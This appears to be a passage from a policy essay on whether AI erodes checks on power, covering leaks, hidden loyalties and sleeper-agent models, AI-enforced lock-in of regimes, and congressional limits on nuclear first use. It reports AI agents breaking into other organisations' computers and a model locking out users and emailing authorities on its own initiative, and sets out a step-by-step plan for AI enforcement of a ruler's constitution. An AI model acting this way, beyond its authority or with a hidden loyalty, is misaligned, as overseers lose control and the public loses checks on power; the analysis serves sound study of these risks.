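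In practice, people's decisions to refuse are not independent, and a leader can sometimes find someone else to carry out the order. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy both refused President Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, and the next official in line dismissed him. But the departures of the two who refused helped turn the public against Nixon. Soldiers also influence each other's decisions. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

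Developers and governments will face pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in the armed forces, so loyalty to one leader would not come about automatically. But Forethought warns that leaders have real authority and can use it to ask for obedience. In one of its scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. A war or an emergency could rush such a system into service before anyone had settled the question.

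The report next discusses hidden loyalty, which would mainly reduce the number of people able to leak. An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve the institution that bought it while working for somebody else, as a human spy does. Officials working with it would have nothing to leak because they would notice nothing wrong.

Researchers have built demonstration models, called "sleeper agents", that hide a behaviour until a trigger appears. The deception in these models is basic and easy to find, and Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to hide a loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, partly because doing so would take a great deal of technical work, and therefore human engineers. This protection is another instance of the leak model, and it would weaken if AI systems took over AI research and fewer engineers were watching. Better detection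 tools could offset this, though outside auditors may have weaker AI or less access to training data than the company they are examining.

If one company, or a few people within it, had exclusive access to by far the strongest AI, a leak might reveal exactly what they were doing without giving anyone the means to stop it. A legislature can only impose a sanction if soldiers, police or officials can enforce it. Many groups with equally good AI could keep each other in check.

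AI development was already somewhat concentrated when the report appeared. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Forethought considers the danger of someone seizing power much greater with a single leading project. But it thinks executives could seize power even if several companies remained, because a few senior people inside one company might gain abilities that they hid from everyone else.

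Singular and hidden loyalties matter most once governments and armed forces use AI widely. Legislators who approve military budgets would presumably notice robots replacing soldiers, and could object years before anyone gave an unlawful order. Forethought responds that competition between states could push armed forces to automate quickly. It also argues that a plot would not need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups. It adds that a leader who no longer needed human supporters might hold power indefinitely.

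### Leaks and disagreement inside secret agencies

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former US government national security lawyer, makes an argument that doesn't depend on such advanced systems. She calls security agencies' use of AI a "double black box", because the agencies work in secret and even their experts often cannot explain how an AI system reached its result. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from her book, she writes that AI seems "at least at first blush" to weaken several checks on the executive, including leaks and tensions between agencies.

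Much of Deeks's reasoning concerns who understands what the government is doing. Officials with experience of covert action or air strikes can usually recognise a bad plan, but fewer can judge an AI system. Some officials freely admitted to the staff of a commission that Congress created to study AI and national security that they did not understand basic AI concepts. An official who cannot tell that a system has gone wrong has nothing to leak. Deeks also expects the few people who do understand the systems to be prone to groupthink, which would make dissent less likely.

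Government lawyers are another source of resistance, and Deeks thinks they will lose influence to engineers. Engineers, who may have no training in law, decide which outcomes a system should favour. Lawyers may not be able to find out what data a contractor used or whether someone collected it illegally. Even before AI, American intelligence officials misunderstood how some of the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the secret court that supervises surveillance.

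In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks says she values the "tug" between departments that share a broad goal but disagree about how to reach it. She expects AI to give more power to the Defense Department and the CIA, which are adopting high-risk systems fastest, and less to the State, Justice and Treasury departments. A diplomat's objection would then carry less weight, even if the diplomat still attended meetings.

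Deeks calls this a hypothesis and says she has no direct evidence for it. Alan Rozenshtein, her interviewer, doubted it because the Treasury and the State Department also do a lot of analysis that AI could help with. Deeks agreed and urged those departments to use AI to keep up. If they did, AI might even strengthen disagreement, since State Department analysts could test the Pentagon's conclusions with their own tools.

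Sometimes officials may not meet at all before an AI system acts. Deeks warned in an essay for Just Security, an online forum on national security law, that autonomous American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate to armed conflict without any human deciding to start one. Officials would have had their last chance to object when they set the rules for those tools, perhaps months earlier. Congress might not know what to ask about afterwards. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, notes that legislators may not learn whether an AI system produced an important intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail.

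Deeks illustrates the value of informing more people with the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. She thinks Congress would probably have given President Johnson a much narrower authority to use force if more policymakers and legislators had known the truth. The failure did not involve AI, but it suggests that the number of informed people matters for the quality of a decision as well as for the chance of a leak.

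### Records and suppliers

AI systems also create evidence that human plotters might not. People can conspire without leaving a record, but a developer can record every instruction an AI system receives and every action it takes. No OpenAI employee noticed the Medicare intrusion when it happened, but the company found it in such records weeks later.

Records help only if someone independent can read them, and officials can destroy them, as some did in the Iran-Contra affair. The records might also never exist. Forethought suggests that a chief executive might demand unmonitored access to the strongest AI, on grounds such as productivity or legal liability. A search that takes eight weeks can identify a culprit but is too slow to prevent a quick act.

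A large project also needs outsiders to make the chips, lay the cables and supply the power. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and data centres may cost hundreds of billions. In Just Security, Deeks argues that technology companies and foreign allies have leverage over the American government because it needs their information or infrastructure. Allies who cooperate with American forces may also see some of the systems those forces use, and their caution could influence American choices.

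Patel doubts that AI developers would restrain their customers, because they have pressed for the use of their products in national security and have often warned that regulation would hamper innovation. Suppliers may also know too little to leak or refuse. Today's chip makers and builders would add to the number of people who knew that a project existed, but, like most of the Manhattan Project's workers, few of them would know what its leaders meant to do.

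### Would an AI system refuse?

If AI systems replaced the people who might refuse, the systems might refuse in their place. Tests that Anthropic reported in 2025 provide some evidence that they can. Its model Claude Opus 4 had access to a computer and instructions to take the initiative. When it came across serious wrongdoing by its users, it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out and emailing journalists or the authorities. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The tests were also artificial, and someone plotting in secret would be unlikely to tell a model to take the initiative.

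The intrusions of 2026 are less encouraging. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, failing to respect a limit even though no superior had ordered or pressed them to cross it.

Whoever controls a model can change what it refuses. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already have access to "helpful-only" versions with few safety guardrails. It adds that the military AI of 2025 simply follows instructions, leaving human operators responsible for obeying the law. A model that refused unlawful orders in public tests would offer little protection if a leader could use a different version in private.

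Designing a system to refuse the right orders is also difficult. In her conversation with Rozenshtein, Deeks described an experiment in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. The programs differed, for example, in whether they counted a few seconds of speeding. The limits of a president's power to use force are much vaguer than a speed limit, so writing software to enforce them would probably be harder.

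Deeks was answering Rozenshtein's argument that humans are hard to read too, and that an AI system might come to follow the laws of war more reliably than a soldier. She accepted that this could happen, since a machine does not get tired or see its friends die. But a system can follow the rules for choosing targets and still obey a leader who had no right to start the war.

Soldiers given the same order can each judge it for themselves, but copies of one AI model will probably all respond in much the same way. A refusal may therefore stop the whole operation, which a single soldier could not do, but if one copy complies, the others are unlikely to object. This is one reason Forethought wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers.

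### People who still speak

People have continued to disclose what AI systems do. In the autumn of 2026, a security researcher came forward to say that his own tool had caused the WorkOS incident. Insiders at AI companies also spoke out that year about the dangers of their work. These disclosures suggest that *p* has not fallen to zero, but they are weak evidence about secret decisions. The researcher was admitting to an accident, and a general warning about AI gives a legislature much less to act on than a document proving that a particular order was given.

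Deeks counts on employees inside AI companies to report abuses, even if AI becomes far more capable. These employees might be more willing to speak than soldiers or spies, who accept secrecy as part of the job, though nobody has measured this. But they would have to be far more willing to make up for there being fewer of them. In Grimes's model, 50 insiders are as likely to expose a secret as 5,000 only if each is about a hundred times as likely to talk.

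## Could a strategic advantage gained with AI become permanent?

A plot that needs only fifty people may stay secret long enough to succeed, but the plotters can still lose what they have won. Rivals may catch up, allies may desert, and a later government may give the power back. Late accountability becomes hopeless only if the gain survives all of this. Writers on AI usually call a gain on that scale a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the holder "to achieve complete world domination".

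Bostrom's definition covers what the holder could do, but not whether the holder would do it or how long the result would last. Anyone who fears a permanent advantage therefore has to show that the lead is large enough to overcome every rival, that its holder would use it to do so, and that the resulting dominance would last.

A government is beyond later correction only if it gains a crushing lead, uses it to dominate its rivals, and keeps that dominance. If it never uses the lead, foreign states and domestic voters keep whatever power they had before. If it conquers its rivals but loses control ten years later, nobody can revive the dead, but survivors can put the conquerors on trial and rebuild their own institutions, as much of Europe did after 1945. It also matters who would do the correcting, because a country could dominate every other country and still hold honest elections, which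 would let its own citizens restrain it when foreigners could not.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates from the first test on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Some writers think the United States passed up world domination in those years. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* says it could in theory have become an unchallengeable world government, and that there was serious discussion of building up the arsenal, threatening to use it, and carrying out the threat if necessary. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a forum post on the cost of atomic bombing, also treats a four-year lead as decisive. By its estimates, atomic bombing cost about a tenth as much as firebombing by 1950, when the stockpile exceeded a hundred bombs.

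For most of those four years, though, there was hardly any stockpile. The historian David Rosenberg counts nine bombs in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, probably had parts for about seven bombs when it reported to President Truman in April 1947, and none was fully assembled.

In 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, released the Harmon Report, a study of what atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would achieve. It concluded that the bombs would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*) but would have little effect on the population's will to fight and might even strengthen it. American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime.

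Readers of Bostrom's book argued over this case in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014). One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it had used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its factories, in 1941 and 1942. The Harmon Report's figures support the second reader's view. The American lead was probably too small to be decisive until close to the end of the monopoly, when production sped up.

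### Why nobody used it

Preventive war means attacking a rival now because it may become too dangerous later. Senior American officers took the idea seriously, mostly in private. The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll reported in December 1947 that the United States should revise its traditional idea of aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this, and bracketed the relevant paragraphs before sending him the report.

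Some civilians called for war only if the Soviets refused certain demands, a position Perkins (1994) distinguishes from calling for war outright. The philosopher Bertrand Russell hoped that a threat of war would make the Soviets accept world government or international control of atomic energy. The monopoly would then have reshaped the world without another bomb being dropped, but if the Soviets had refused, those making the threat would have had to start the war or admit they were bluffing.

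The American government did neither. It proposed international control in 1946 through the Baruch Plan, which failed, and then mostly waited. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, American nuclear diplomacy in 1947 and the first half of 1948 focused more on Britain than on the Soviet Union.

Gentile gives two reasons why preventive war never became official policy. It was unclear what would justify it, since neither Soviet leaders' hostile speeches nor a successful atomic test amounted to an attack. Americans also believed strongly in never striking first. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile is wary of the memoirs because he thinks Truman projected the later doctrine of deterrence onto years when planners were mainly preparing to win a war.

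Truman's conduct at the time is better evidence. In July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked him to give the armed forces physical custody of the bombs. All the Joint Chiefs and service secretaries supported the request. As Wellerstein (2025) recounts, Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused the request. But that September he assured military leaders that he would order the bomb's use if necessary.

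### Restraint that voters did not impose

A democracy held the world's only nuclear weapons for four years after Nagasaki without using them again, but its voters had little to do with that restraint. When they re-elected Truman in November 1948, they did not know how few bombs he had or that the Joint Chiefs had sent him a proposal for striking first. Two months earlier he had tacitly approved NSC-30, a top-secret paper that left the decision to use the bomb to the president alone. The restraint came largely from Truman's own horror at what he had ordered in 1945, and a different president might have felt less of it.

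Public opinion mattered more when somebody spoke openly. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force quickly removed him from his post. Accountability in this case came before any attack, but the American nuclear monopoly had already ended, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what effect publicity would have had in 1947.

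Truman also had little temptation to resist. His advisers expected a long war in which the United States would probably lose Western Europe and might not win. One participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that a cautious government would refuse an even gamble between world domination and destruction. A leader who could dominate the world without risking destruction would need far more self-control to refuse, and no president has been in that position.

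### The end of the monopoly and the hydrogen bomb

The American lead in atomic weapons did not last. Soon after Hiroshima, James Chadwick, the chief British adviser on the bomb, said that any nation with the raw materials could make one in five years without American help, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. General Groves thought the Soviets might need twenty. They took four, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, although other American officials were already analysing the test's radioactive debris.

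The government responded by seeking a new lead. Very few people took part in the debate over the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee of scientists unanimously advised against rushing to build it. The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against a crash programme, while the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee lobbied for one. Truman referred the question to three senior officials, who met him on 31 January 1950 for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the officials said yes, he told them to go ahead with the American one.

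He announced the decision the same day. Congress then had more than two years to refuse the money before the first full-scale test. So the decision was open to correction, at least within the United States, though voters could not read the scientific advisers' case against it because their report stayed secret until the 1970s. This second lead lasted only about three years.

### How an AI lead could grow

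If AI followed the same pattern, the leader could expect to stay ahead for a few years before others caught up. The argument that AI could be different depends on how a lead changes over time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country could become dominant without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and is tentative about its conclusions.

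He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for this argument means AI that can do both mental and physical work in place of people. An economy today cannot use its output to make more workers at short notice. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson's charts use the equation

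Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where *Y₀* is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is *k* times its current output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose a leader starts with an output of 60 and grows at an initial rate of 10 per cent a year. The table compares its share of the two sides' combined output in two cases. In the first, the rival starts at 40 and learns nothing from the leader. In the second, the rival copies everything but stays exactly a year behind.

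| Year | Leader's output | Leader's share against the isolated rival | Leader's share against the copying rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60% | 52% |
| 5 | 120 | 67% | 55% |
| 9 | 600 | 86% | 67% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 98% | 92% |

If both economies grew at the same constant rate, their shares would never change. The equation gives infinite output in year ten, so it must stop holding before then, and the last row shows only the direction of the trend. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, the shares will barely change.

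Even with accelerating growth, being the largest economy is not enough to stay ahead if other countries can trade with each other. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (A share of a quarter cannot rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give 73 per cent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

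No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. A leader would still have more than half of the total, and output would soon recover if it were doubling every year or faster. A leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

Davidson's essay considers whether one company could do this. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's productive equipment and buildings, which are worth about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of these assets and doubled them every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely, partly because a government would have strong reasons to step in.

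### Copying, theft and sabotage

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to make each discovery itself, while followers can read its papers, hire its engineers, take apart its products or steal its designs. This is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in September 2024 gave others a good idea of how such "reasoning" models worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

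DeepSeek let anyone download R1. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If the rival in the table's last row were three months behind instead of a year, the leader would reach only 78 per cent. That is still a large lead, because a fixed delay matters more as growth accelerates. Epoch could compare only published models, so the true gap may be wider if companies hold back their best systems.

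Copying would be hard to stop. American AI companies would compete to sell their systems abroad, and factories in Germany, for example, could use them to build robots. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. An alliance might make that effort against authoritarian rivals, and American controls on chip exports are already a step in that direction. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do so, because it could override companies that wanted to sell abroad.

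Open markets and rival companies help a democracy's technology spread, which makes its lead over other countries less likely to last. A government would need tight control over its companies to stop that spread, and some of that control might also help it resist its voters. The same control could therefore remove both foreign rivals and voters as checks on the government.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the essay's forum version, thinks Davidson overestimates how easily rivals could copy the leader. The commenter argues that once AI systems had replaced the human researchers, foreign agencies would have nobody to recruit, and that stopping AI systems from leaking would be easier than silencing a whole industry. This is the earlier argument about missing witnesses, applied to foreign spies instead of whistleblowers. It may be right about research, but it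 barely applies to products, since a customer who buys a robot can still take it apart.

Rivals might try to stop an AI project rather than wait to copy it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a competitor's project if it saw the competitor making a bid for dominance. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of new models, and escalate to bombing data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and hope it would discourage anyone from making such a bid.

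Sabotage of this kind resembles the preventive war that Truman rejected. It can work only if the rival notices the bid in time and can tell it from ordinary research, which may be difficult if the decisive progress happens in software inside an existing data centre. Attacking a data centre might also start the war that the attack was supposed to prevent. Sabotage is also flawed as a check on secret power because citizens play no part in it. A foreign intelligence service might learn of a secret project before the legislature did, as Stalin's had by 1945.

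Existing nuclear weapons also limit what a lead can achieve. According to Time's article, 500 atomic bombs would be as decisive as 50,000, so an American lead in numbers would matter little once a rival had enough. A country with 2 per cent of world output could deter an attack if its nuclear missiles could survive a first strike. To dominate it, the leading country would have to find and disable the missiles or build a near-perfect defence. Davidson leaves military questions aside, so his essay does not establish whether economic dominance would be decisive in Bostrom's sense.

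### Software that enforces a ruler's aims

A lead could also last because its holder used AI to fix the rules in place. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, builds on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Under this definition, society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as few of the possible long-run outcomes remain.

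MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the system the means to enforce it, for instance through military and police robots that obey it and prevent anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
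4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions have not drifted away from it.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

Past regimes have ended because rulers died, heirs wanted something different, subjects rebelled, new technology upset the old order, or foreigners invaded. MacAskill thinks AI could weaken all these causes. If Stalin had been able to train a close imitation of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A later ruler might not need much surveillance, because most of the population could be AI systems designed to approve of the regime. Individual countries could do the same without ruling the world, though outsiders could still interfere.

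The plan depends heavily on its first step. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that developers cannot yet make their systems reliably respect even simple limits. A ruler who handed enforcement to such a system might lock in something different from the constitution. Better training methods may solve this problem, but bad rulers could then use the solution too.

The fourth step raises a different difficulty, because an AI system trained in one decade would eventually have to rule on inventions and conflicts that nobody foresaw. Reading the constitution narrowly might make the regime too rigid to survive, but reading it freely would let the regime drift from what the founders intended. MacAskill's partial answer is that a constitution can include instructions for its own revision, though the more freedom those instructions allow, the less the founders will have locked in.

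### A poor record of predicting permanence

People have often expected power to last and been wrong. Hitler's followers spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. Groves overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last by a factor of about five. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

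MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not guarantee future upheaval, because history could be like a roulette ball, which moves wildly and then settles in a slot. The analogy is partly fair, since every earlier tyrant was mortal and had to rely on other people. But we can see a roulette wheel slow down, whereas the evidence that history will settle comes mostly from technologies that do not exist yet. MacAskill says he is not confident that the relevant events will happen, only that they are likely enough to matter.

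In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule would not be forever. For citizens who wanted to hold a dictator responsible, though, a few centuries would be effectively permanent. Hanson also objects to one of MacAskill's remedies, a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with that much power would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to make the halt last.

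### How a temporary lead could have a permanent result

A temporary lead could still be dangerous if its holder used it to make a lasting change, even if all these objections are correct about the lead itself. Under Russell's proposal, for example, if an American threat had forced the Soviet Union to accept inspectors in 1946, a monopoly of a few years might have produced a world authority that lasted much longer.

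Davidson gives an example from space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country that had reached 90 per cent of world output took a matching share of the solar system's resources, its rivals would catch up in knowledge when technology stopped improving, but it would still own 90 per cent of the energy. Its temporary lead in technology would have given it a permanent advantage in resources. He is less sure that a country with 60 per cent of output could take nearly everything, since others would see what was happening and might try to stop it.

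Political power can grow in stages too. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will keep power for ten years. In that time they develop the means to hold it for another twenty, and then for another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one stage to the next, as an illustration with invented numbers makes clear:

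- If the leaders run a 10 per cent risk of losing power in every decade, their chance of lasting a century is about 35 per cent, and their chance of lasting a thousand years is below one in 30,000.
- If they run a 10 per cent risk in every stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before, ten stages cover 10,230 years. Their chance of lasting that long is also about 35 per cent, though they will almost certainly fall in the end.
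- If the risk also halves at each stage, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power at all.

Historical regimes mostly resemble the first case. Sceptics about lock-in expect future regimes to do the same, because plots, mistakes and succession crises keep occurring however long a regime has lasted. MacAskill's argument requires something like the third case, in which leaders use each period of safety to remove the causes of the next crisis. The risk starts at 10 per cent in all three cases, so an observer could not tell from the first ten years which kind of regime was forming. By the time the difference became obvious, it might be too late to act.

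The first stage could be fairly short. A group with a one-year lead in AI might use it to place systems loyal to itself in the army and the courts, or to disable rivals' projects. A two-year inquiry would report after the lead had ended, and the legislature might by then be unable to act on its findings. MacAskill thinks the point of no return may come before anyone has the technology for indefinite control, since leaders need only stay in power until they can build it.

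He also gives a more benign example, the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has influenced the country for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to build superintelligent AI and creates AI-enforced institutions in the same spirit, the founders' choices could affect the world for far longer than they could have imagined. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that America will win the AI race, though a country can want to win without wanting to make the result permanent. Article V of the Constitution lets later generations amend it, and Americans have done so 27 times. An AI system enforcing a ruler's constitution would allow amendments only if the ruler had chosen to include such a clause.

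## Which checks can act before a decision becomes irreversible?

People have to set up any check on an irreversible act beforehand, usually before they know which act it will have to stop. An amendment clause, for example, helps later generations only if somebody writes it in while people can still refuse the ruler. It helps to ask whether each check operates before the act, whether the person it restrains can switch it off, and whether it still works while the plan is secret.

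Britain's wartime veto over the atomic bomb did well by this standard. It applied before the bomb was used, no American president could cancel it alone, and the British government already knew the secret. But Britain consented in July 1945. A well-designed check can still change nothing if the overseer wants the same thing as the person it oversees.

### Consent from Congress

A bill before the US Congress, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised that strike. Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues introduced it in January 2025, with a companion bill from Representative Ted Lieu in the House. The Council for a Livable World, an arms control advocacy group, says the bill is meant to stop any president from launching a nuclear strike without prior approval,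 but the text does not restrict retaliation. The ban would lift once the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. It is unclear whether it would lift while missiles were still in the air, because they would arguably not have struck anyone yet.

Neither version appears to have left committee. PolicySoup's *S. 192 (119th) Bill Overview* still showed the Senate bill in committee in July 2026, and in May WTFVote's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* listed no action on the House bill after its referral to two committees. Markey also drafted the restriction as a US Senate amendment (2025) to the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

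The ban on spending is a weak check on the launch of a missile that is already in its silo, because launching it costs almost nothing extra. The ban is more effective against a war as large as the one with Iran, which needs new money that Congress can refuse. The Pentagon estimated that this war, which began in February 2026, had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations in Iran* (2026).

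A ban on first strikes without congressional approval would matter mainly because it would make such an order unlawful. Sirota argues in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that military leaders could then reject a first-strike order that came without proof of that approval. This would have helped an officer like Harold Hering, because it is much easier to find out whether Congress has declared war than whether the president is sane. But no technical barrier would stop an officer who wanted to obey the order.

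A stricter rule could give part of the launch code to somebody outside the executive. But a launch system cannot distinguish first use from retaliation, so this requirement would delay both unless warning sensors could unlock the system. An enemy might also try to kill whoever held that part of the code.

### When a president ignores the vote

On 23 June 2026 the Senate joined the House in directing President Trump to withdraw American forces from the war with Iran. It was the first time both chambers had taken such a step since the War Powers Resolution of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Trump ignored them (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). A month later, a coalition complained in a letter published by Demand Progress (2026) that the administration was escalating the war instead of complying.

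Congress had used a kind of resolution the president cannot veto, a procedure that administrations of both parties have called unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*. Trump's party then lost heavily in the elections of 3 November, when voters named the war among their main concerns. Sixteen days later, the Senate rejected another resolution against the war by 51 votes to 48. Democrats, who take over the Senate in January, are now considering limits on funding, but Senator Peter Welch warned that the president can move money within the Pentagon.

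War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense* concludes that Congress cannot legally enforce its statutes against a disobedient executive and has to rely on appropriations, oversight and impeachment. All three take months, which is too slow to stop a nuclear strike that takes minutes.

A consent rule would at least put the burden on the president, who would have to obtain consent, whereas in June Congress had to enforce its refusal. But this advantage disappears if nobody in the launch chain insists on seeing proof of that consent.

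### Telling a few people first

A weaker bill in the US Congress, *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, would require notice instead of consent. The defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before the strike, that the president's decision to strike first was "valid and legal". The bill sets no minimum interval, so the secretary could send the certificate a minute before launch. The leaders would have no power to object.

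The bill also exempts any strike ordered after American sensors detect a missile heading for the United States or an ally. The missile need not be nuclear, so a conventional missile fired at a NATO country could remove the need for a certificate. Representative Gabe Vasquez endorsed the bill because of the war with Iran and said that Congress and the American people "should have a say", according to his office's *Rep. Vasquez Backs Bill to Prevent President from Unilaterally Escalating Iran War* (2026), but the bill would give them only a letter. PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed it in committee in June 2026.

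The certificate would have some value because a second official would have to take personal responsibility for the strike's legality. If the defense secretary refused, the president would have to dismiss the secretary and find someone willing to sign, much as Nixon had to find someone willing to fire the Watergate prosecutor. That might take hours, and people would notice.

Existing practice is closer to this bill than to Markey's. On the Tuesday before American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed the eight senior lawmakers who usually receive such notice for an hour. He telephoned them shortly before the attack and reached seven, according to KIOS's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). The Armed Services Committees received notice only after the strikes had begun.

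So a few legislators had about four days' warning, which is much better than being told afterward, as they were with the Maduro raid. They could object to Rubio in private but could not share classified details with their colleagues. Thomas Massie and Ro Khanna, who were not in the group, were preparing a House vote that week to restrain the president, but the attack came first. Secrecy was only part of the problem, since officials had openly hinted at military action and Congress could have voted sooner.

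### A public rule with secret details

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson would let citizens decide beforehand whether a secret policy is justified, and the government would keep only the details from them until a later review. In Sagar's example, a government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval to have them, but would not have to say where they were.

Sagar objects that giving reasons for a secret may itself reveal it. Sometimes the secret is that a programme exists at all. In 1944, for example, a public debate about whether to build an atomic bomb would have revealed to Germany that the United States was building one. Somebody must therefore judge how much harm an explanation would do, and that job falls to the executive, which can use it to avoid explaining anything or to offer reasons too general to be useful. As evidence, Sagar cites the refusal of governments, for most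 of the previous half-century, to publish even the total budget of the American intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, warned that publishing a single figure would soon lead to debate about what it contained.

The CIA disclosed the total intelligence budget for 1997 and 1998, but regular publication began only in October 2007, after Congress passed a law requiring it. The 2007 figure was $43.5 billion. Officials have kept releasing totals since then without having to explain each programme, which suggests that the executive had overestimated the harm of disclosure and that a legislature can overrule it on such questions. Publishing totals does not resolve the objection about programmes whose existence is secret.

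The rule suits nuclear first use fairly well. Everybody knows the weapons exist, and Congress could openly debate who must consent to using them first without discussing any targets. The rule could also apply to a government AI project that the public already knew about. Voters might approve the project on condition that no official could use it against domestic opponents, while its design stayed secret. Reviewing the details later would do little about an act that happens only once, so the rule is useful here mainly because the public decides beforehand.

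### Delays and expiry dates

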